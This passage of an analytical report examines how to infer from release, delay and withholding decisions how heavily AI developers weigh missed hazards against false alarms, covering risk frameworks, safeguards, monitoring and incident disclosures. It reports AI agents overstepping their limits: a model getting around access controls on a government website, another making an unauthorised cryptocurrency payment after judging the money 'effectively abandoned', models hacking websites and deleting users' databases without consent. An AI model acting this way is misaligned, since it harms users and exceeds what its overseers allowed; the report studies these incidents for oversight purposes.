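The choice of column has a large effect on k. At the 10% probability of hazard supposed earlier, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra implies that k is above 9. Suppose instead that OpenAI only delayed the model, that the delay caused a tenth of the loss from cancelling a safe model, and that the company expected the extra work to remove the hazard completely. The loss from the delay would be 0.1F and the expected loss from release would be 0.1M, so the delay implies only that k is above 1. These figures are invented, but the lower bound on k would also fall sharply for any other delay that causes much less loss than cancellation.

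This case is probably best coded as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 as a named product, with a link to GPT-6.2 and a note that the length is disputed. An analyst could then estimate k under both readings and report the difference.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the company's latest delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay proposes laws to slow the most advanced AI development and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

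Reporters disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, wrote that the company had pushed back training by at least six weeks, although the headline mentions a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that it had delayed the public release of its latest model and limited employees' use of it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) could leave readers expecting a January launch. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, specified that Anthropic had delayed pretraining.

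Amodei's own words support Lotz and the body of Nolan's article. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, so there was no finished model to release, and customers would have to wait longer for one. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay.

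However, Johnson's version has a basis in the essay. Johnson quotes Amodei describing two other decisions, one about releases and one about internal use, but the article conflates them with the six-week delay. The essay therefore provides three entries.

| Decision | Model | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining | The next one, unnamed | At least six weeks, from November | Security of the weights, alignment |
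| Pause general release | More than one, unnamed | Until misuse filters improve | Filters below the standard for more capable models |
| Limit internal use | One, unnamed | Not given | Further testing, stronger monitoring and controls |

Only the middle entry is a decision to withhold models from the public. It has no exact dates or model names, and without the names an observer can't look up the models' test results. The pretraining delay is better documented, but it belongs with OpenAI's training pauses in a separate dataset of development decisions, not in the release table. Anthropic had no test results for a model it had not yet trained, so it could not have compared the model's probability of being hazardous with a threshold in the usual way.

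The length of the delay would still be uncertain, because Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work had not gone well enough by January. Statisticians call such a duration censored, because an observer knows only its minimum. Recording the delay as six weeks would understate it if Anthropic extended it.

There is also no public schedule to measure the delay against. Below StanislavKrym's post, a commenter asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. Neither has evidence, but the first raises a fair question about what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it would not have started pretraining until December, it gave up less than six weeks. If it lost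 the full six weeks, the setback could be considerable. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but other developers have also withheld models or restricted access to them. In May 2022 Google presented Imagen, an image generator, but decided not to release its code or a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and the social biases in its training data. In February 2023 Meta limited access to its language model LLaMA to approved researchers to prevent misuse, and in June it withheld Voicebox, a model that could imitate voices, for a similar reason.

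The action field should distinguish what a company intended from what happened. Meta restricted access to LLaMA, but somebody leaked the weights within about two weeks, and anyone could then download them. Restricted access is still the right entry for estimating Meta's k, because that is what Meta chose, but an estimate of how much harm restriction prevents should treat the model as effectively public.

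Later cases from these companies are less informative about safety. In spring 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek postponed its R2 model that year after trouble training it on Huawei chips, according to the *Financial Times*. Coding either delay as caution would be a mistake, because a company that can't get its product to work has no reason to weigh false alarms against missed hazards.

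Several other companies published safety information after releasing their models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper that contained no assessment of dangerous capabilities, and a version published in *Nature* that September added a safety evaluation. Coding these models from the documents available today would make the releases look better documented than they were. The dataset should therefore record when each safety document appeared as well as whether one exists.

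### Decisions that leave no public trace

A company that has not announced a launch date can postpone the launch, or abandon a model halfway through training, without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, but explained this publicly only in March 2023. Without that explanation, it would look to an observer as if Anthropic had released its first model when it was ready.

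There are signs that many more such decisions exist. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission, but the public record contains only a few occasions that would fit. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. If either company has decided never to release one of its unreleased models, nobody outside the company can include that decision in a dataset.

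Companies also decide what goes into their own safety documents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei noted that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Even a long document may leave out a meeting at which executives nearly cancelled the launch, and such a close decision would be the most useful evidence about k.

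#### Internal use

When a company keeps a model from customers, its employees may still use the model to write code or train a successor. The model can then do damage from inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The simple table assumes that holding a model back prevents harm, but a company that withholds a hazardous model and still uses it widely avoids only some of the risk.

Companies also make decisions about internal use. OpenAI's safety overview states that the company introduced an alignment evaluation that a model like GPT-6 Astra must pass before employees can use it. Each pass or failure would be a separate decision, but outsiders learn little about them. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less than a page long, in a document of more than 70 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on internal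 deployment.

More of these decisions could become visible. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio employee-like access. Lotz reported that it is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research on more capable ones. Nolan notes that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments for internal training runs. If those assessments included a date, a probability of harm and the resulting decision, they would supply much of what the public record lacks. A fixed 14-day wait would reveal nothing about how a company weighs the risks of a particular model, because the wait is the same for every model.

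#### Routine releases

The most common omissions are launches that nobody thinks of as decisions. On September 29, 2026, the day after it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released a smaller model from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) focused on the model's performance and price, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* gives as a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. Yet OpenAI had to decide that Sol was safe enough to release, and comparing that decision with the one to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra could be informative. If the company thought GPT-6.1 Astra was 10% likely to be hazardous and Sol 3%, the two decisions would imply that k was between 9 and about 32, assuming that each kind of error would be as bad for one model as for the other.

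Leaving out routine releases also makes a company look more cautious than it is. Between September 3 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI released at least seven models:

- GPT-6 Astra, on September 3
- GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the second half of September
- GPT-6.1 Sol, on September 29
- GPT-6.1 Terra, for which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on October 26
- GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17

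The developer withheld one of eight models, GPT-6.1 Astra. An observer who counted only the three Astra models after the August slowdown would conclude that it withheld one in three.

This difference also affects the minimum k. As with the developer that held back 30% of its models, the highest possible threshold is the average probability of hazard divided by the share of models held back. Suppose OpenAI's average probability of hazard across all eight models was 6%. Because it held back one in eight, its threshold was at most 48%, and k was at least 1.1. An observer who applied the same 6% to the three Astra models alone, one of which was held back, would get a maximum threshold of 18% and a minimum k of about 4.6. Applying 6% to them is wrong because OpenAI's average for the Astra models was probably higher than its average for all eight.

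The public record understates developers' caution when it omits unannounced delays and overstates it when it omits routine releases. Nobody outside the companies knows how many decisions of either kind are missing, so there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### How many decisions are usable

To be usable for estimating k, a decision should concern outside access to an identifiable model and have a date known to within about a month. The developer should also have given a safety reason for holding the model back, or have released it with new safeguards or extra tests because of a specific danger. About a dozen decisions in the record up to December 2026 meet this standard.

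| Developer | Held back | Released with safeguards or extra tests | Examples left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4: GPT-2, open-weight model (July 2025), GPT-6 Astra (August 2026), GPT-6.1 Astra | 3: open-weight model (August 2025), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-4.1, June 2025 delay, training pauses |
| Anthropic | 1: Claude Mythos Preview | 1: Claude Opus 4 | First Claude, unnamed launches paused in 2026, pretraining delay |
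| Google | 1: Imagen | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Meta | 2: LLaMA, Voicebox | 0 | Behemoth |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | Grok 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | R1, R2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra qualifies because it came with stricter cyber safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these might hinder some legitimate security research. The first Claude could arguably join the list, but Anthropic's main concern was that a release would speed up the whole field, not that the model itself might do or enable harm.

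The totals are approximate. Counting every release with a system card would add dozens of decisions, most of them easy, and counting each stage of GPT-2's release would add three. A stricter standard would lower the totals, because the entries are not independent. OpenAI's delay and later release of its open-weight model were two steps in one process, as were the slowdown and release of GPT-6 Astra. Four of OpenAI's seven decisions fall within about three months and concern closely related models.

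xAI and DeepSeek may have held models back without announcing it, or considered all their models safe enough to release, so their zeros don't mean that either company puts little weight on missed hazards. All six AI developers together provide about 12 decisions on ten models, while the pesticide study had 242 decisions on 18 chemicals.

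## What developers believed and what happened afterwards

The dozen or so usable decisions show what developers did with their models, but not how likely they thought each model was to cause serious harm. An observer needs that estimate to bound k. Many of the outcomes are also missing.

### Levels and ratings in place of probabilities

AI developers mostly describe hazards by what a model can do. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The factor of five is part of a measure of capability, not an estimate of how likely harm is. A very capable model may be unlikely to do harm if its safeguards are good.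 Anthropic thinks the developer of a model that crosses a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but it doesn't translate "strong" or "significantly" into probabilities.

OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model, so the estimates may exist inside the company. But its published tiers describe capabilities in words, and it releases a model if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", which it doesn't quantify. OpenAI's older, overlapping *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of highly capable models before release. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*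 that it was very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough.

Google DeepMind also uses capability levels. In April 2026 it added a lower set, which triggers assessment and mitigation when a risk is significant but not yet critical (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Google DeepMind (2025) says its process includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Such a determination would help an outsider estimate k only if the company also published the probability it had found acceptable.

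In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a series of Risk Reports that would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The August report gives a formula for the risk from misaligned models. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies the probability that the problem exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists the values only as "high", "low", "somewhat low" and "very low", and gives no grade for the harm that undetected, pervasive misalignment would do. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, a low probability times a low unmitigated share comes to between 0.01% and 1%. Releasing a model would imply that k was below 9,999 at the lower figure, or below 99 at the higher one. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that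 anyone can measure its terms.

Even a one-word rating can be unclear. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models, because the summary rated alignment risk "low" and the main text rated it "very low". If "very low" means 0.1% and "low" means 1%, anyone who relied on the uncorrected summary would have put k below 99 instead of below 999. A rating can also stay the same while the belief behind it changes. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" in August but was less confident in it, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

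Outsiders may also think a rating is wrong. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. That matters for judging Anthropic's safety, but less for estimating its k, because decision-makers who sincerely believed the risk was very low would have acted on that belief whether or not the evidence justified it. For the same reason, an observer should use the rating from the time of the decision. Anthropic has since revised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low", but its staff couldn't have acted on the revision in the spring.

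### What "cannot rule out" might mean

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, as it wrote the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

To infer a probability of hazard from this phrase, an observer needs to know how likely OpenAI thought it was that the model was Critical, and how likely a Critical model would be to cause serious harm if released with the safeguards OpenAI had at the time. Suppose a Critical model would have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and a model below the Critical level would cause none. "Cannot rule out" could mean either a 5% or a 50% chance that the model is Critical. At 5%, the probability of hazard is 1%, and holding the model back implies that k is above 99. At 50%, the probability of hazard is 10%, and holding it back implies only that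 k is above 9.

OpenAI slowed Astra when the model might be Critical and released it after determining that it was. These decisions can be consistent because the probability of hazard depends on safeguards as well as capability, and OpenAI had added safeguards before the release. To use invented figures, suppose that in August the model had a 30% chance of being Critical and a Critical model had a 20% chance of causing serious harm, so the probability of hazard was 6%. In September the model was certainly Critical, but the new safeguards had cut the chance of harm to 1%. Holding back at 6% and releasing at 1% are consistent with any k between about 16 and 99.

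### How an error in the odds affects k

The bound on k from a single decision equals the odds against hazard, so an observer who misjudges the developer's odds by some factor will misjudge the bound by the same factor. If a developer held a model back believing the probability of hazard was 1%, but an observer assumes the developer believed it was 10%, the observer will put the minimum k at 9 instead of 99, which is too low by a factor of 11.

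Observing more decisions won't fix this if the observer makes the same error each time. The developer that held one model back at 5% and released another at 2% appeared to have a k between 19 and 49. But if the observer overestimated the odds of hazard tenfold in both cases, the true probabilities were about 0.5% and 0.2%, and k is between 190 and 490. Both sets of probabilities are consistent with the decisions, so the observer couldn't detect the mistake from the decisions alone. A pessimistic developer with k = 9 and an optimistic one with k = 99 will make identical choices if the pessimist always thinks the odds of hazard are 11 times as high as the optimist does.

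The upper end of the range for k is about 2.6 times the lower end in both versions. An observer who knows only how risky a developer considered its models relative to one another can therefore work out this ratio, but not where the range lies.

### Test results, experts and internal statements

A failure rate in a test isn't a probability of hazard, though it is the most obvious substitute for a developer's beliefs. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the error rates in one set of safety tests don't represent ordinary use, because it built the tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to exceed its authorised scope in 48% of one set of tests when it ran without safeguards. If OpenAI had put the probability of serious harm at 48% when it released Sol,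 its k would be below 1.1, so it would have considered a missed hazard hardly worse than a false alarm. More likely, most of these attempts would do little harm, safeguards would stop many of them, or OpenAI devised the test after Sol's release.

An observer also has to convert a rate per task into a probability per model. Zvi points out that in one Anthropic evaluation the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, or about two per 100,000 occasions. If an observer took this rate as the probability of hazard for a released model, the observer could conclude from the release only that k was below about 47,000. But if customers gave the model a million similar tasks, about 21 incidents would be likely, and the probability of at least one would be close to 100%. The bound inferred from the same test result therefore depends heavily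 on how much people use the model and on whether one hacked website counts as serious harm.

Comparisons between models are more useful. OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is some evidence that OpenAI considered Astra less likely than Sol to misbehave on its own. But Astra was also much better at hacking, so OpenAI may have thought Astra was more likely to be hazardous overall.

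Experts could provide actual probabilities, but these would be their own beliefs, not the developer's. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. An outside forecaster would have had to guess what OpenAI's tests found before guessing what the results meant. If the forecaster said 10% and OpenAI's executives believed 1%, the bound on k would again be off by a factor of 11.

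Internal statements would be better evidence, though a company's staff may not agree with each other. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an unusual public record of such a disagreement. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages and documents and had it review a draft of the August Risk Report. In the review, which Anthropic published, Claude wrote that the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic's policy at least establishes whose belief counts in this case, because it gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

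A developer's published rating may already include some of its caution. Anthropic raised that same rating from "very low" to "low" although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". It repeated the higher rating in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents. OpenAI also adds safety margins, for instance by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. If a developer believes the risk is 0.1% but publishes a rating that corresponds to 1%, holding the model back implies that k is above 999. An observer who treated the rating as the developer's belief would conclude only that k is above 99. As with the safety team that inflated its forecasts, the observer would have mistaken part of the developer's aversion to missed hazards for a belief about the model.

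### Declaring a threshold and acting on one

If a developer announced that it would hold back any model with more than a 5% chance of causing serious harm, it would be declaring a k of 19. It would give up nothing by saying so until a valuable model reached 6%, and only its decision about that model would show whether it really weighed false alarms that way. A published capability threshold is even weaker evidence, because it contains no probability and usually requires better safeguards instead of a cancelled release.

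Developers have also changed their thresholds, and a single number can't represent those that now depend on competitors' decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite of Anthropic's policy that softened its commitment to pause. Anthropic also no longer promises to meet its recommendations for the industry regardless of what competitors do. OpenAI once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but in April 2025 it said that it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

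The most informative change concerns biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May 2026 it has covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may significantly help such groups but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the threat more closely. If Anthropic had learned that the old threshold included fairly harmless models, it lowered its estimate of q, and its k may not have changed. If it moved the threshold because complying would have been expensive, the old wording overstated its k. The change of wording fits both explanations. Zvi expects any leading developer to modify or ignore a threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to treat an obviously risky model as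 if it had crossed one.

One of the people who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 never expected them to be binding in the way that an estimate of k would require. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, this person describes the goal as giving companies a strong reason to get safeguards ready in time, which works if falling short would be embarrassing, even if the commitment isn't ironclad. On this view, a strict threshold reflects how hard a company wanted to push its own staff, and the company might still release a model that crossed it.

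### Models whose outcomes nobody sees

In what statisticians call the selective labels problem, a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. For example, a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case because OpenAI withheld it. GPT-6.2 Astra's record can't show whether withholding GPT-6.1 was a false alarm, since OpenAI may have fixed the problems that made GPT-6.1 dangerous.

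An observer can't reliably use the incident rate among released models to estimate the rate for withheld ones. The estimate would probably be too low, because a developer holds back models that look riskier than the ones it releases. Bail studies can compare a judge with more lenient ones, but there is no more lenient decision-maker to compare a developer with.

Sometimes the reason for holding a model back is unclear. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff heavily used an internal model called Model 2 for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised for customers, too dangerous for them, or likely to help competitors catch up. If Anthropic kept it back because it was specialised, the decision was not a safety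 alarm and can't be counted as a true or false one. Internal use will produce some outcomes, but how Anthropic's engineers use the model under supervision is a poor guide to how the public would use it.

### Safeguards that hide the hazard

If a safeguard works, the absence of harm afterwards doesn't show whether it was needed. Let h be the probability that a model would cause serious harm without safeguards, and r the fraction of that probability that remains with them. From outcomes, we can estimate only the product, rh. A model with h = 40% and a filter that leaves a twentieth of the risk has the same 2% chance of causing serious harm as a model with h = 2% and no filter.

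OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions that stop it from writing demonstrations of working attacks and can interrupt anything that looks like offensive hacking. If nobody ever uses Astra for a major cyberattack, we still won't know whether the alarm in August was false, because the restrictions may have prevented one. The cost of the safeguards is some evidence of what OpenAI believed. According to The Next Web, safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing the model needs. If OpenAI was minimising its expected costs, it must have expected the monitoring to prevent losses at least as large as the cost of that extra computing. But either a high probability of moderate harm or a low probability of terrible harm could justify the expense, so it doesn't show which of these OpenAI expected.

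Anthropic accidentally produced some evidence about what happens without a safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched these with another Claude model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

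This doesn't show that the filters are unnecessary. Finding no misusers among 50,000 people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6 in 100,000. At that rate, a model with 100 million users would have 6,000 misusers. Contractors may also differ from the public, and somebody planning an attack would have had no reason to know that the filters were off. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, so for eleven months Anthropic had no easy way to notice misuse. The company concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

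### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of its own models' misbehaviour, on a page it set up after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first six cases under a new disclosure framework in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were 19 by October 16. The earliest was from January and the latest from October 6, but most had happened in May or June.

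In a case that OpenAI labelled "critical", an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment. In its recorded reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". These reports include the facts an observer would want about any failure: which model acted, what it did, when OpenAI found out and how serious OpenAI considered it.

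But both incidents happened during training or testing, not while customers were using the models, so neither was a missed hazard in the release table's sense. Delaying a launch wouldn't have prevented them. The models could reach the live internet during those stages, and OpenAI has since blocked that access.

Incidents of this kind are better evidence about beliefs than about outcomes. A company whose model breaks into a website during testing should raise its estimate of what the model might do after release, provided it notices before making the release decision. The cryptocurrency payment happened on June 26, but OpenAI discovered it only in September, so it can't have contributed to the decision to slow GPT-6 Astra in August. A dataset should therefore record when the developer discovered each incident as well as when it happened.

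OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that, after its release, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire company databases without their consent. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The incident is a missed hazard if lost databases count as serious harm. They probably don't by OpenAI's definition, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

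The number of incidents also depends on what the observer counts. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Three weeks later, it had published only 19 cases. OpenAI said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Without such a standard, a developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that does neither. Anthropic discovered its own three website hacks only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test records.

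### Harm that is late, hard to attribute or very rare

Harm from a release may take a long time to appear. Somebody could use a model to plan an attack that takes a year to carry out, or to steal data that nobody misses for months. Recent releases will therefore tend to look safer than older ones, which have had more time to go wrong. An observer could compare models over the same period after launch, such as the first six months, but would then miss any harm that took longer.

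It can also be hard to prove that a model caused the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an agent that made a user's computer unusable by changing its system. The cause was fairly easy to establish because the agent was working on that user's machine. Investigators generally need to know which tools an agent used and how it reasoned, and the paper recommends which information developers should keep for them. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no such records. Even with full records, investigators would still have to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the model.

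The severity of harm varies even more than its probability. The published incidents include an unauthorised payment, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. If a model has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million incident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected losses are $0.5 million and $10 million, so the disaster accounts for 95% of the total expected loss. But across 25 such models, an observer would expect to see about one of the smaller incidents and would have only a 0.25% chance of seeing a disaster. The record of outcomes would therefore consist almost entirely of the smaller incidents, which hardly mattered to the release decisions.

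### Bounds with missing outcomes

An observer can still work out the possible outcomes for the models that were held back. Suppose a developer has released 25 models, three of which caused serious incidents, and held back five others. Anywhere from none to all of those five could have been false alarms. If all five were hazardous, the developer caught five of the eight hazardous models and never held back a safe one. If all five were safe, it caught none of the three hazardous models and needlessly held back five of the 27 safe ones.

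These possibilities have different implications for k. If the developer followed a threshold and its probabilities were right on average, the hazard rate among released models can't exceed the threshold, as in the outcome test for judges. That rate was 3/25, so the threshold is at least 12% and k is at most 7.3. Under the same assumptions, the hazard rate among the models it held back must be at least as high as the threshold, which gives a minimum for k.

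| False alarms among the five held back | Hazard rate among the five | Range of k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 to 7.3 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.25 to 7.3 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.67 to 7.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.5 to 7.3 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 to 7.3 |
| 5 | 0% | None fits |

More false alarms imply a higher minimum k, because they show that the developer was willing to hold models back on weaker evidence. With five false alarms, no threshold fits, since the models it held back would have been safer than those it released. But this could easily happen by chance. If each of the five models had a 20% chance of being hazardous, all five would turn out safe about a third of the time. Since the observer doesn't know which row is right, the only firm result is the ceiling of 7.3.

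The ceiling is also uncertain. If two of the 22 apparently harmless releases did serious harm that nobody has discovered or traced to the model, the hazard rate is 20% and k is at most 4. If eight of the 22 had strong safeguards, those eight might have done serious harm without them. Leaving those eight models out makes the rate 3 in 17 and the ceiling 4.7. It also raises the number of unknown outcomes from five to 13, so the share of all 30 models that would have been hazardous without safeguards could be from 10% to 53%.

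The developer may also have been wrong about its models. If it believed that each of the 25 models had at most a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, its k could be as high as 49, and the three incidents would be due to poor estimates or bad luck rather than a tolerance for risk.

Finally, the ceiling applies only to harms like the ones that occurred. If all three incidents were deleted databases, the developer may have been willing to accept a 12% chance of deleting a database. It could still refuse to release any model with more than a 0.1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic, which would mean a k of at least 999 for that hazard.

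## How many decisions an estimate needs

Even an observer who knew the exact probability of hazard that a developer assigned to each model would need a long record of decisions to estimate k precisely. Laidlaw and Russell's theorem implies that ln(2/δ)/(dε) decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within ε, with at most a probability δ of failure, where d is the density of decisions near the threshold.

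### Hundreds of decisions for a low threshold

Suppose a developer's threshold is 1%, so k = 99, and the hazard probabilities it assigns to its models are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. An observer wants to estimate the threshold to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, which would put k between about 82 and 124.

1. Beliefs that range evenly over an interval of 0.1 have a density of 1/0.1, so d = 10.
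2. With ε = 0.002, dε is 0.02. In other words, 2% of decisions fall within 0.2 points below the threshold and another 2% within 0.2 points above it.
3. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69.
4. Dividing 3.69 by 0.02 gives about 185 decisions.

At a threshold of 0.1%, or k = 999, the same relative precision requires an ε of 0.02 percentage points, and the number of decisions needed rises tenfold to about 1,850. Estimating k therefore takes more decisions for developers that give more weight to missed hazards.

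After 185 decisions, every threshold that still fits the record will probably be within 0.2 points of the true one. An observer who reports the midpoint of the remaining range needs only about 75 for the same precision, because the gaps on either side of the true threshold partly cancel out. But Laidlaw and Russell's lower bound implies that with 14 decisions or fewer, no method can guarantee this precision for every problem with the same density. The public record contains about a dozen usable decisions from four companies.

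With 12 decisions and the same even spread of beliefs, there is a 28% chance that no model falls below the 1% threshold. The developer would then release nothing, and the observer would have no upper limit on k.

The even spread is also unrealistic, because a developer with these beliefs would hold back nine models in ten, whereas OpenAI withheld one of eight in autumn 2026. If instead nine in ten models are routine, with a negligible probability of hazard, and the rest have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 10%, the density near the threshold falls from 10 to 1. Locating a 1% threshold to within 0.2 points then takes about 1,850 decisions instead of 185.

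No developer has made 185 major releases. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts only flagship models and major new versions. From the start of 2023 to mid-2026, it lists 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, eight for Google, seven for Meta and five for DeepSeek. At OpenAI's rate of about three a year, 185 releases would take nearly 60 years. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* counts much more loosely but still lists only 100 models for OpenAI and 30 for Anthropic, and the decisions to release most of the additional models were probably easy.

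### Simulations of the forecast-based method

The method that compares forecasts with outcomes can work with shorter records, at least when the asymmetry is mild. Krüger and LeCrone (2019), in *Forecast Evaluation Under Asymmetric Loss*, tested it on simulated forecasters whose α they had chosen, and it estimated α precisely. The J-test rejected rational forecasters about as rarely as it should and usually detected forecasters who used the wrong model. These results largely held when the simulated data included extreme values, correlation over time and sudden shocks.

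*Macroeconomic Forecast Evaluation Under Asymmetric Loss* (Hoss, 2016), a dissertation that Krüger supervised, describes simulations of this kind in detail. Each simulated forecaster learned from 50 to 200 past observations and then made 50 or 100 forecasts. The true α ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and Hoss repeated each setting 5,000 times. The outcome depended on two variables and random noise. When the forecaster used both variables, the average estimate of α was very close to the true value, and the estimates varied less in longer records. The J-test rejected these forecasters about 5% of the time, as intended, though slightly more often when the record was short and the asymmetry was strong.

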